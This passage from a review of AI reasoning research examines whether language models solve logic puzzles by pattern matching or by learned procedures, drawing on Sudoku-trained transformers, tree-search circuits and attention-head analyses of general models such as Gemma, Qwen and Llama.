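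György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, consider this a general consequence of how developers train models. Training reduces the average error on problems drawn from some distribution, but a low average doesn't guarantee what they call exact learning, which requires zero error on every possible problem. They prove that even for a very simple kind of classifier, a learner will learn shortcuts unless it gets an enormous number of examples or its designers tailor it to the task. They concede that newer models often fix the failures researchers report, but say it is unclear whether the improvement extends beyond those cases.

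### Where matching would be consistent

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define pattern matching exactly in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Two fragments of input are interchangeable if swapping one for the other never changes the output, as with "B is a knave" and "B always lies" in a puzzle. A learner can infer that two fragments are interchangeable from examples in which they appear in the same context and lead to the same result, and can then swap them in a new context. The coverage of a training set is every input that such swaps can reach from a training example. Under this definition, pattern matching works only within the coverage.

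Chang and colleagues tested this on small transformers, using tasks made from random lookup tables, which had no rule to discover. Accuracy stayed at chance, one in 50, outside the coverage, no matter how long the models trained. Within the coverage, accuracy depended on how many shared contexts had shown that two fragments were interchangeable, and one context was rarely enough. When a model succeeded, its hidden states for interchangeable fragments formed tight clusters.

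A pattern matcher could be very consistent where its training data covers the possible puzzles densely. If each person in a two-person Knights and Knaves puzzle can make any of 20 statements, there are only 400 puzzles, and a training set could easily contain all of them in many wordings. A matcher would solve them on every attempt, with any familiar names. It would also have a high consistency ratio, because changing a statement would produce another puzzle covered by the training set. With eight people and 20 statements each, there are about 26 billion puzzles, so the matcher has to assemble its answers from smaller pieces.

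A familiar problem can also look new. The instruction *reverse this list, then reverse it again* may not appear in any training example, but it requires nothing new, since it leaves the list unchanged. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) recommends calling a combination of operations unseen only if its overall effect differs from that of every combination in training. Such hidden equivalences, together with how well training covered the individual operations, explained much of the variation in the transformers' scores on chained tasks.

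If a model is matching patterns, it should fail repeatedly on the same puzzles, because it lacks the same fragment each time. It should make more errors on rare combinations of clues than on common ones that take the same number of steps. Its wrong answers should resemble the answers to familiar puzzles, and it should sometimes fill in cells that look plausible individually but together violate a clue. A solver that used correct rules but occasionally slipped would instead make more errors on longer deductions.

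Chang and colleagues also found that when one input affected the output by two routes, their models failed to form a single representation of the intermediate result. Training on written steps reduced the number of examples needed but didn't fully solve the problem. This weakness may matter for logic puzzles, which have many inputs that act by two routes. In the running example, B's kind determines both whether A has told the truth and whether B has.

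### Patterns that the prompt selects

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) defends a more moderate view called context-directed extrapolation, in which a model extends patterns from its training to new cases and the prompt determines which patterns it uses. For a base model, examples in the prompt determine the pattern. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", it outputs 12, because both sums in the examples are one too high. For a model trained to follow instructions, a description of the task can be enough.

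One of Bonial and colleagues' examples is a puzzle about five books on a shelf. The red book is to the right of the grey one, the black is to the left of the blue, the blue is to the left of the grey, and the purple is second from the right. The order must be black, blue, grey, purple, red. Bonial and colleagues say that base models fail on such problems when given only the question, but can solve them after seeing a few solved examples. They think the solved examples direct the model to patterns it already has, rather than teaching it to reason about order.

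This differs from parroting because the model can handle material that no training text contained. For example, it can continue a sequence of random tokens. If A was followed by B earlier in the sequence, the model outputs B after the next A. But Bonial and colleagues also cite research that found this ability to be weaker for tokens that are rare in the training text, whereas a fully general copying rule would work equally well for all tokens.

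They say a model would count against their view if it kept applying its knowledge to new problems after changes that ruled out any help from training patterns. It is hard to tell when a change has ruled out that help, because Bonial and colleagues include patterns learned in later training, and a developer may have trained a reasoning model on huge numbers of generated puzzles. Much of their evidence for the limits of models also comes from systems several generations old. Their view plausibly describes those systems, but it supports few firm predictions about which new puzzles a current model will fail.

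### Probability, memory and noisy steps together

A model may also combine familiar patterns with real step-by-step work. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses shift ciphers to separate the two. These ciphers move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. The task isn't a logic puzzle, but in it a shift can be both difficult and familiar. A shift of 13 takes the most counting, since larger shifts are quicker to count in the other direction, but it is also by far the most common online, where people use it to hide spoilers.

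Researchers gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 seven-letter strings to decode, each encoded with a shift cipher. Without written steps, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. When it decoded one letter per line, it averaged 32 per cent, and the results showed three influences.

One factor was how likely the correct answer was as a piece of text. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26 to 70 per cent depending on this probability. A model might write the letters S, T, A, Z and then answer STAY, because STAY is a more likely word. This fixes the answer if the Z was a mistake, but makes it wrong if the correct answer was STAZ. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 wrote wrong letters but still gave the right answer for 34 of 100 common words, compared with only one of 100 nonsense strings.

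Memorization showed up as a jump in accuracy when the letters were shifted by 13. With that shift, GPT-4 still reached the right answer despite wrong letters on 55 of the 100 common words, perhaps because it could also go straight from the coded word to the answer.

The rest of the curve looked like the result of following a procedure with some errors. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and rose again towards 25, where moving one letter forward does the same as moving 25 back. Neither memorization nor word probability would produce that shape. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. Writing out the letters mattered too, because performance fell to about the level without steps when Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4 print asterisks instead.

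A puzzle solver that mixed matching and deduction in the same way would make mistakes that neither explains alone. In the changed form of the running example, it might correctly derive line by line that A is a knave, and then answer "A is a knight" because that is the answer to the familiar puzzle.

### When a pattern is a rule

A model could learn the pattern "if X says that Y is a knave, then X and Y are of different kinds" from examples. If it can put any names in place of X and Y, it has also learned a valid rule of inference. Logic textbooks present rules in this form, for example that Q follows from "P or Q" and "not P". A conventional SAT solver spends much of its time matching this second pattern to clauses, and nobody considers its answers unreliable for that reason. Saying that a model matches patterns is therefore an objection only if one also says how abstract the patterns are,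 as Zimmerman and colleagues' concession already implied.

A rule differs from a familiar pattern in how freely the model can use it. A rule works for rare names as well as common ones, and the model can use the result as input to another rule, as many times as the puzzle requires. By that standard, copying random tokens falls somewhere between the two.

Chang and colleagues' definition gives a stricter test, because a model can't succeed outside the coverage by swapping interchangeable fragments. They say a model can also generalize by using a property of an operation or by reusing one operation in several places. Their random tables ruled out both, but logic puzzles allow them. For example, the order of two clues joined by "and" makes no difference, and the same elimination step recurs throughout a grid. However, researchers need the complete training set to apply the test, and outsiders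 don't have it for commercial models. With an open model, they can instead check whether the same components carry out the same inference wherever it occurs in a puzzle.

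## Learned algorithms in small models trained on puzzles

Researchers can run that check most thoroughly on small transformers that they train from scratch on puzzles, because they know everything the model was trained on and can inspect every hidden state. These experiments show that next-token training can produce a procedure that works on new puzzles. In a few cases, researchers have also worked out much of the procedure by examining the network's internals.

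### Training on a solver's steps

In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024), Shah, Dikkala and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with 42 million weights on Sudoku. From a public collection of three million puzzles, they kept the 1.9 million that a conventional solver could finish without guessing, using seven common human strategies. They trained on 1.8 million of these and tested on the rest.

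The model reads the given cells and then writes the missing ones, each as three tokens: row, column and digit. An answer can list the cells in any order, so the researchers tried training examples that listed them in a random order, in a fixed order from top left to bottom right, and in the order in which the solver had filled them.

They did the same with 320,000 zebra puzzles, which they generated in symbolic form with three to six positions and three to six attributes. The solver for these puzzles combined up to three clues at a time. The table gives results in per cent.

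| Order of cells in training | Sudoku cells right | Sudoku puzzles solved | Zebra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52 | about 1 | almost 0 |
| Fixed | 58.6 | 7.2 | 79.4 |
| Solver's order | 94.2 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Solver's order, with beam search | 98.0 | 94.2 | 92.0 |

Beam search is a decoding rule that keeps several partial answers at each step, here the five most probable, and outputs the best one at the end. The fixed order worked much better on zebra puzzles than on Sudoku, probably because many of the zebra puzzles were small.

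The order in which a model fills the cells matters because some cells are much easier than others at any given moment. If the top-left cell depends on a long chain of deductions, a model that must fill it first has to complete the whole chain in its eight layers. A model that starts with an easy cell can use the result in its next step. To solve a Sudoku this way, it has to find a cell whose digit can be deduced from the current grid, then work out that digit.

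Shah and colleagues separated these two tasks by having the solver choose each cell and the model supply only the digit. The model trained on the solver's order got 99.0 per cent of cells right this way, so most of its earlier errors had come from choosing cells it couldn't yet work out. In one example, it filled a difficult cell wrongly while an easy one was available. It was also more likely to overlook cells that were easy because of their box, perhaps because the input gives each cell's row and column but not its box.

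The same help barely improved the model trained on random orders, which reached only 54.6 per cent. Shah and colleagues suggest that this model failed to learn the easy deductions because it was constantly trained on cells too hard for it. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) supports this idea with a simpler task, working out which points in a network are connected by a path. Ye, Fu and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can answer correctly when no two connected points are more than 3*ᴸ* steps apart. Training examples within that limit push the model towards the exact algorithm, while examples beyond it push the model towards a shortcut based on how many links each point has. Zhang and colleagues found a similar shortcut in BERT, which counted rules.

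### Whether the order must come from a solver

Shah and colleagues' conclusion that a transformer needs the solver's order to learn Sudoku is too strong as a general claim. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained a masked diffusion model without any solver's order. Such a model learns to fill blanks anywhere in a sequence instead of only predicting the next token. It solved fewer than 7 per cent of puzzles when it filled the blanks in random order, but almost 90 per cent when they used its own output scores to decide which cell to fill next.

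This result also weakens the explanation that hard cells prevent a model from learning easy ones, at least for diffusion models, because this one was trained on hard blanks throughout. In both experiments, the model had to fill easy cells first when solving a puzzle. The best order is not necessarily a human one. In *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026), a diffusion model solved 91.8 per cent of Sudokus with a learned filling order, compared with 76.6 per cent with an order based on human solving logic.

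Shah and colleagues' model was more limited, because they had removed every puzzle that their seven strategies couldn't solve. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025) reports that the model's score falls to 67.2 per cent on the unfiltered collection. Since about 63 per cent of that collection passed the filter, this score and the one on the filtered puzzles imply that the model still solved about a third of the puzzles that the seven strategies couldn't, though some of those were presumably lucky guesses.

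Giannoulis and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on traces from a different solver, which used only the simplest deductions, guessed when these ran out, and went back to try another digit when a guess led to a contradiction. The model solved 98.9 per cent of the unfiltered puzzles. Changing the procedure in the traces therefore removed most of the failures without enlarging the network.

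### What a Sudoku model represents

High scores on new puzzles don't show what happens inside the model's layers, so Shah and colleagues looked for signs of candidate sets, the digits that could still go in each empty cell. They gave the model a cell's row and column. If the solver had n candidates for that cell, they compared those with the model's n top-scoring digits. The average overlap rose from 93 per cent with 35 cells filled to 99 per cent with 75 filled, although no training example had listed any candidates. The comparison covered only puzzles the model solved correctly. It is also a weak test near the end of a puzzle, because most empty cells have one candidate left and the model only has to produce the correct digit.

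Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, examined the hidden states directly. They trained an eight-layer model with the same dimensions as Shah and colleagues' on 2.7 million unfiltered puzzles. Their solver first fills every cell that has only one candidate, then places any digit that has only one possible position in a row, column or box, and guesses only when neither rule applies. Special tokens in its traces mark the start of a guess and its failure. The model filled 97.5 per cent of 150,000 held-out grids correctly.

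This model represents each placement, such as "5 in row 3, column 7", as a single token, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 placement tokens. The network receives these tokens as arbitrary labels that don't show whether two placements share a row or a digit, so it had to learn the layout of the grid from the traces.

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained three sets of probes on the hidden state at the token that ends the list of clues:

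| Question the probe answers | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | 80% |
| Could digit *d* go in this cell if it is empty? | 729 | 100% |
| Is digit *d* already in this row, column or box? | 243 | 100% |

The last two sets reached perfect accuracy in the middle layers. Earlier studies of a transformer trained on the board game Othello found that it represented the board square by square. The Sudoku model instead organises information by the 27 groups that the rules apply to: nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

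Some simple arithmetic explains why it can have perfect information about candidates and imperfect information about the cells' contents. For a given cell, let *n_d* be the number of its three groups that already contain the digit *d*:

$$n_d = [d \in \text{row}] + [d \in \text{column}] + [d \in \text{box}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If the cell is empty, *d* is a candidate exactly when *n_d* is 0. A probe of this kind compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so it can read candidates directly from the information about groups. It can't recover the digit in a cell the same way, because when *n_d* is 3, the cell may contain *d*, or it may be empty while *d* appears elsewhere in its row, its column and its box.

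The candidate probes provide further evidence that the model builds each cell's candidates from facts about groups. For a given digit, the probes for two cells in the same row point in partly similar directions in representation space, and the probes for two cells that share both a row and a box are more similar still. Probes for cells that share no group are nearly unrelated.

### Whether the model uses that representation

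To test whether these directions affect the output, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 positions in which the model was about to place a certain digit. They changed the hidden state only along the three directions for that digit in the target cell's row, column and box, setting the value along each direction to what it is just after the placement. In effect, the altered state falsely encoded the digit as already present in all three groups.

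If the model relies on this information, it should now treat the placement as illegal. Patching the fourth layer lowered the placement's score by about 25, from an average of 16.8. The model's top prediction changed in over 99 per cent of cases. In about 73 per cent of cases, the new top prediction was a legal move on the real board, so the patch usually redirected the model instead of just scrambling its output.

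The 99 per cent figure is less informative than it looks, because patching the layers before the fourth also changed the top prediction at least 95 per cent of the time, even though the probes indicate that the stable representation of groups doesn't form until layer 4. A large enough disturbance can change a prediction without affecting anything the model normally uses. The drop in score is better evidence, since it was largest at layer 4 and as small as 8.7 in earlier layers. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they used only one patching method and that others could test the result further.

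### From candidates to a move

Suppose the cell in row 5, column 5 is empty. Row 5 contains 1, 4 and 8, column 5 contains 2, 6 and 9, and the central box contains 3, 7 and 8. (The 8 is in a cell that belongs to both the row and the box.)

| Group | Digits already present | Candidates left for the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Row 5 | 1, 4, 8 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 |
| Column 5 | 2, 6, 9 | 3, 5, 7 |
| Central box | 3, 7, 8 | 5 |

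Only 5 remains. Sudoku players call such a cell a naked single.

Attention heads in the model's middle layers do much of this checking in parallel, whereas a person would probably check the groups one after another. Many of these heads attend mainly to one row, column or box, or to three neighbouring ones. A head lowers the score for placing a digit anywhere in its group if the digit is already there, and raises it if the digit is absent. In the example, a head that covers row 5 would lower the scores for 1, 4 and 8 in the empty cell, and other heads would do the same for the digits in the column and the box, leaving 5 as the only digit whose score no head lowers.

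Kniazev and Fijalkow tested three such heads by replacing each one's output with its average over many puzzles. The scores of illegal placements in the head's own group rose by 0.9 to 1.7, while those in a comparable group elsewhere on the grid fell slightly. Each head therefore enforces the rule in its own group.

Before the last feed-forward network, the correct digit for a naked single already scores highest of the nine in 98.8 per cent of cases, but the model still has to select which cell to fill. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons, individual units in that network, that make this selection for naked singles. Each neuron becomes active only when one particular cell has exactly one candidate. Of the grid's 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron each and the other ten have two.

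An active neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount and leaves other cells almost unchanged, so it doesn't have to encode which digit is right. In the example, when the neuron for row 5, column 5 is active, 5 would stay ahead of the other eight digits in that cell and overtake placements in other cells.

The researchers confirmed this on 1,000 positions with two naked singles. They disabled the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The score of the correct placement there fell by 11.4 points and its probability by 59 percentage points, while the placement in the other cell gained slightly. The model had been about equally likely to fill either cell, so it filled the other one instead.

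These neurons find cells that are ready to fill, the task that caused most of the errors in Shah and colleagues' model. The same neuron makes this inference for any digit and any arrangement of the other cells, which goes well beyond matching a familiar board. But the model has no general detector for naked singles that it can apply to any cell, and has instead learned the same rule separately for each of the 81 cells.

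### Backward chaining in trees

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) recovered a second algorithm, from a six-layer transformer that finds paths through trees. They gave the model the links of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, along with the root and a goal, and it had to output the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it was right on 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new ones.

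The task resembles a simple proof. If each link stands for a rule such as "if A, then B", a path from the root to the goal is a chain of rules that proves the goal. Backward chaining starts from the goal, finds a rule that leads to it, then finds a rule that leads to that rule's condition, and so on. Forward chaining, which BERT failed to learn, works in the opposite direction.

Suppose the path runs from the root R through A and B to the goal G, and other branches lead elsewhere. The model has to output A as its first step. It gets there as follows:

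1. In layer 1, the attention head copies the start of each link to the position of its end, so the position for B now also holds A. The head also copies the goal, G, to the last position in the prompt.
2. In layer 2, the head at the last position looks for the link that ends in G and copies its start, B.
3. In layer 3, the head looks for the link that ends in B and copies A.
4. A is directly below R, so the model outputs A.

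Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do this "deduction heads." The same operation works for any link in any tree, so it is closer to a general rule than the Sudoku model's separate neurons are.

The researchers tested this account by replacing a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the head only passes on that node, the swap should not hurt performance. The model kept almost all of its performance for paths of up to five links, the longest that five deduction heads can follow.

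The model has two further methods for paths too long for its exact algorithm to trace within the available layers. First, it stores pieces of the path at positions whose tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them in the last layers. When the researchers overwrote these stored pieces, predictions for paths of up to four links didn't change, but those for paths of more than five links became much less accurate. Second, the model uses a heuristic: it is more likely to predict a child of the current node if that child has children of its own. This often works on long paths but doesn't guarantee a correct step.

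Writing out intermediate steps can ease the limit on depth. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees this way, and that the ability carries over to trees that weren't in its training data.

Whether a model learns such an algorithm depends heavily on its training examples. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), small transformers had to find the next step towards a goal in a network of one-way links. Randomly generated networks rarely required looking more than a step or two ahead, and a model trained on 883 million of them did poorly when it had to look further. A model trained on examples that the researchers had balanced to make shortcuts useless was nearly perfect. For each point in the network, it stored which other points could be reached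 from there, and each layer combined these records to cover longer paths. But a model trained on problems with up to 12 steps of lookahead could handle only 13 or 14. Larger networks were harder to learn, and neither adding weights nor having the model write out its steps solved that problem.

### Where the explanation stops

The Sudoku models learned from a solver's traces, so they didn't have to discover which moves to look for. Their success is evidence that next-token training can teach a transformer to carry out a procedure, but much weaker evidence that ordinary text would teach the same one, because people rarely write out every step in a useful order. Still, the models did more than copy the traces. Five of Shah and colleagues' seven strategies only eliminate candidates, and their traces listed only placements, so the model had to do the eliminations in its layers.

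Kniazev and Fijalkow's circuit explains how the model makes the most common forced move, but not how it places a digit that has only one possible position in a row, picks a guess, or restores the board after a guess fails. They also don't fully explain how the attention heads select which positions to attend to. Solving the hardest puzzles depends on these unexplained parts.

The model also fails on 2.5 per cent of grids, or about 3,750 of the 150,000 in the test, whereas a conventional Sudoku program fails on none. It got 98.4 per cent of cells right, which implies that its errors cluster, with roughly two thirds of the cells in a failed grid wrong on average. These look more like errors that follow from one another, perhaps after a wrong guess, than like occasional slips. Shah and colleagues likewise found that their model's first mistakes tended to come early, when many cells were empty,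 and that further mistakes followed.

Studies of these specialist models don't explain how a general language model solves the same puzzle either. Shah and colleagues gave 3,000 Sudokus to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general models of the time, and neither solved any. In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), two newer general models without special training scored 63 and 78 per cent on 150 generated Sudokus, but the scores don't show how the models solved them. Brinkmann and colleagues caution that their findings don't support the broader claim that transformers have general reasoning abilities.

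The Sudoku circuit depends on a fixed layout, which most logic puzzles lack. Every Sudoku has the same 81 cells and 27 groups, so a network can dedicate a neuron to each cell. One zebra puzzle may involve bakers and red houses and another violinists and parrots, with different clues connecting them. To solve such puzzles by a similar method, a general model would need components that can detect a forced choice among whatever people and objects the prompt names.

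## Reasoning circuits inside general language models

Models trained on ordinary text contain attention heads that do part of this job by picking out the relevant rule and fact, whatever letters the prompt uses. So far researchers have found these heads only on problems much simpler than a zebra puzzle, because patching requires pairs of closely matched prompts that the model usually answers correctly.

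### Four kinds of attention head

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, studied Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. (The "7B" means 7 billion weights.) A typical problem has two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts: A is true, B is false and D is true. The model must find the truth value of C. After seeing a few solved examples, it should write a minimal proof: "A is true. A or B implies C; C True."

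The researchers concentrated on the first letter of this proof. Before writing "A", the model has to find the rule that ends in C, ignore the other rule, check A and B, and choose the one that is true. Whenever the models got an "or" question wrong, the first letter was already wrong. Mistral was right on 96 per cent of the questions about the simple rule but only 70 per cent of those about the "or" rule.

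If the question asks about E instead of C, the proof should start with D instead of A. Hong and colleagues copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run with the changed question into the original run, and looked for heads that pushed the model towards D. They found four kinds in Gemma-2-9B. The table shows what one head of each kind does on the original problem and the average share of its attention that goes to its main target, not counting the solved examples.

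| Kind of head | Layer | Position it updates | Main target of its attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 19 | The C in the question | The C at the end of "A or B implies C" (over 85%) |
| Rule-moving | 23 | The end of the prompt | The C in the question (about 50%) |
| Fact-processing | 26 | The end of the prompt | "A is true" (about 60%) |
| Decision | 30 | The end of the prompt | The letter A (about 80%) |

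The rule-locating head stores information about the right rule at the question, and the rule-moving head carries it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The other two heads use this information to find the right fact and then the right letter.

To check the first step, the researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged. They then patched only the part of each head's input used to score positions among the rules. This affected the rule-locating heads most, as expected if they search the rules for the letter in the question. Swapping the truth values of A and B mainly affected the fact-processing heads.

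Hong and colleagues also tested whether these few heads are enough. They ran the original prompt but replaced the outputs of all the other attention heads with their outputs for the changed question. In the table, 1 means the model favors the right letter as strongly as usual, and −1 means it favors the other letter just as strongly.

| Heads left to work normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
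| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four kinds | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule-locating | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except rule-moving | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision | −1.11 | −0.89 |

In Gemma-2-9B the four kinds add up to just 13 heads. Those 13 nearly restore the model's normal preference, and no kind is dispensable.

The test reveals less about the rest of the network. The two prompts are identical up to the question, so anything the model works out while reading the rules and facts is the same in both runs, and the test can't detect it. The test also didn't hold the feed-forward networks fixed. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they traced only the part of the computation that depends on the question.

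This also affects their claim that the models are "lazy", meaning that they do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question. A transformer can't look ahead, so a search for heads that respond to the question could only find activity from that point on. The experiment with swapped truth values is better evidence because it showed that heads at the end of the prompt still read those values from the facts.

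### Reuse, and a comparison with a specialist

After writing "A is true", the model has to cite the rule it used. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral each reuse their rule-locating and decision heads for this, at a later position in the text. Because the letters in each problem are also random, the heads do the same job across different positions and letters, which is limited evidence that they apply a rule rather than recognize a familiar pattern. In the Sudoku model, by contrast, each neuron served a single cell.

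Hong and colleagues also trained small transformers only on these logic problems. One with three layers solved every test problem, but the roles of its parts were harder to tell apart than in the general models. A simple probe could read a partial answer by the end of the second layer, and the model mixed processing facts with writing the proof. Accuracy therefore doesn't require parts with clearly separate roles, which the general models had even though they were less accurate.

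The larger Gemma-2-27B has the same four kinds of head, plus some that attend to the words "and" and "or". Some of its fact-processing heads act on the output directly instead of through the decision heads. The researchers had less computing power for this model and call their analysis of it partial.

Other tasks don't always break down so neatly. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites work on arithmetic that found a "bag of heuristics" instead of one clean algorithm. Even when researchers find a circuit, it may describe an average over many prompts better than any one of them. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), the circuits found in GPT-2, an early language model, for two similar sentences in a grammar task shared only about 13 per cent of their connections. Applying one sentence's circuit to the other pushed the model in the opposite direction to the one intended.

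### Eleven rules in two orders

Hong and colleagues' problem mostly requires the model to look things up. The first letter of the proof already appears in the prompt, so the model has to select and copy it. Evaluating an expression such as "not A or not B" instead requires the model to compute a truth value that may not match any of the facts.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied expressions of this kind. They built prompts from 11 rules of propositional logic, including double negation and De Morgan's laws, with one or two steps of inference. They made 20,000 pairs of prompts and wrote each pair in two orders, with the facts before or after the expression. The prompts in a pair differ by a small change, nearly always to the facts, that reverses the right answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and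 Qwen3-14B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions had to answer "True" or "False" without writing out any steps first.

In one original prompt, A is True, B is False, and C = (not A or not B). Since B is False, "not B" holds, so C is True. The changed prompt makes B True, so neither "not A" nor "not B" holds, and C is False.

To measure the effect of a patch on this pair, the researchers compare the probabilities of the two answers:

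$$PD = P(\text{True}) - P(\text{False}), \qquad dPD = PD_{\text{patched}} - PD_{\text{changed}}$$

Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.1 and "False" 0.9 on the changed prompt, so PD is −0.8. The researchers rerun the changed prompt with one hidden state copied from the original run, and the probability of "True" rises to 0.7 while that of "False" falls to 0.3. PD is now 0.4 and dPD is 1.2, so this state carried much of the information that separates the two answers. When "False" is the right answer to the original prompt, PD is the probability of "False" minus that of "True".

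### From the facts to the query

Chen and colleagues first looked at whole segments of the prompt: the facts, the expression and the query (the closing "C is"). At each layer, they replaced the outputs of the attention heads and feed-forward networks in one segment with an average over the prompt, which removes most of what is specific to that segment. They then measured how much the model's support for the right answer fell. The drop was concentrated in early layers for the facts, middle layers for the expression and late layers for the query. These ranges overlap, so the finding establishes their order but not exact boundaries.

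This order was the same when the prompt gave the facts after the expression, although the stages were closer together, and it held in all four models. That is good evidence that the order comes from the network and not from the layout of the prompt.

When the facts came first, patching single tokens in Qwen3-8B had large effects for three kinds of token. Patching the truth value that ends a fact, such as "False" in "B is False", had a large effect in the first 14 layers. The token that ends the expression mattered in the next ten layers, and the token that ends the query mattered in the last 12. Patching variable names and operators inside the segments had little effect.

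Two of these three results are close to inevitable. The prompts in the example differ only in B's truth value, so the information has to start there, and by the last layer it has to have reached the end of the prompt, where the model answers. The result in between is the informative one. It suggests that the model gathers what it has computed about an expression at the token that closes it. The other prompt order can't confirm this, because when the expression comes before the facts, its tokens have the same states in both runs, and copying them changes nothing.

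Chen and colleagues also report that the middle layers pass truth values from the facts to the variable names in the expression, which must happen if the model fills in A and B before evaluating the expression. But the effect was strongest when the facts came last, and in that order the names come too early to receive the values, so this part of the account needs another test.

The truth values in the facts still affected the answer in late layers, and the effect was larger for rules the models found harder. The correlation between difficulty and this late effect averaged 0.45 across the four models and two orders. Chen and colleagues think a model keeps going back to the facts when it can't compress them into a single result. The correlation fits that explanation but doesn't establish it.

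They sorted the influential attention heads into three groups. Some attend to the commas between segments, some move information towards the end of a segment, and some attend to the words "True" and "False". In Qwen3-8B these groups contain 370 of the model's 1,152 heads, a much larger share of the network than Hong and colleagues' circuit. Disabling the top heads from all three groups at once cut the model's accuracy on a set of test prompts from 96.6 to as low as 52.2 per cent, about what guessing would give. Disabling moderate numbers of other heads did little harm.

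The evidence for separate roles is much weaker in the other model families. Mistral's accuracy fell sharply even when the researchers disabled heads outside the groups. Llama's fell from about 60 to 55 per cent whichever group they disabled. Chen and colleagues also do not know what the feed-forward networks compute. The heads bring the truth values of A and B to the right place, but it is still unknown which components turn them into the value of "not A or not B".

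### Choosing the next step in a written deduction

General models usually write out their deductions, and at each step they must choose what to do next. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) looked for the heads that make these choices in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4. They gave the models solved examples in a strict format. Each step lists the known facts, the one or two selected from them, a rule, and the new fact that follows.

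The model predicted most tokens in these steps with near certainty. It was uncertain mainly when choosing a fact, deciding whether the step needed another fact, and choosing the rule. The model can be uncertain without risking a logical error. Suppose L and Q are true and the rules are "if L then B", "if B then V" and "if Q then V". After deriving B from L, a solver can reach V from either B or Q. Both steps are valid, and the solved examples determine which one the model should imitate.

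Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of prompts that differed in a fact, a rule or the search order in the examples, and patched one attention head at a time. Heads that read facts and rules were in earlier layers than heads that made the choices. In Llama, copying the output of a single head raised the probability of the original rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. But many heads had several functions. One Llama head in layer 17, for example, contributed to more than one kind of decision.

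The researchers then disabled the heads with the largest effects, about 3 per cent of each model's total. The share of correct steps fell to nearly zero, while disabling the same number of random heads reduced it far less. Disabling the selected heads also lowered accuracy on two established logic benchmarks that had not been used to find them. Phi-4's accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent on ProntoQA, where each question has two possible answers, and to 29.2 per cent on ProofWriter, where each has three. The model still wrote steps in the right format, but they no longer made progress towards an answer.

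These heads aren't used only for deduction. Disabling them also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, more than disabling random heads did. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) similarly cautions that the heads supporting written steps in mathematical word problems are not a "pure reasoning-only circuit". The models were not strong solvers even before any heads were disabled. Qwen3-8B got about 65 per cent of steps right and Llama about 50 per cent.

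Further training may build on structures that a model already has from predicting text. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of work and tries another. The researchers computed a pattern of activity from a base model's hidden states. Adding this pattern to a reasoning model's hidden states made the model backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's hidden states did not have this effect.

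### Signs of a wrong step

In *A Modular Dataset to Demonstrate LLM Abstraction Capability*, Atanas and Liu (2025) tested whether a model's hidden states indicate when it has made a bad deduction, which could allow it to correct the mistake. They generated puzzles in which clues determine where people sit and what colours they wear. Each puzzle has one solution and no redundant clues. Llama-3.1-8B solved 67.6 per cent of 10,000 prompts based on two-person puzzles. Each prompt included three solved examples.

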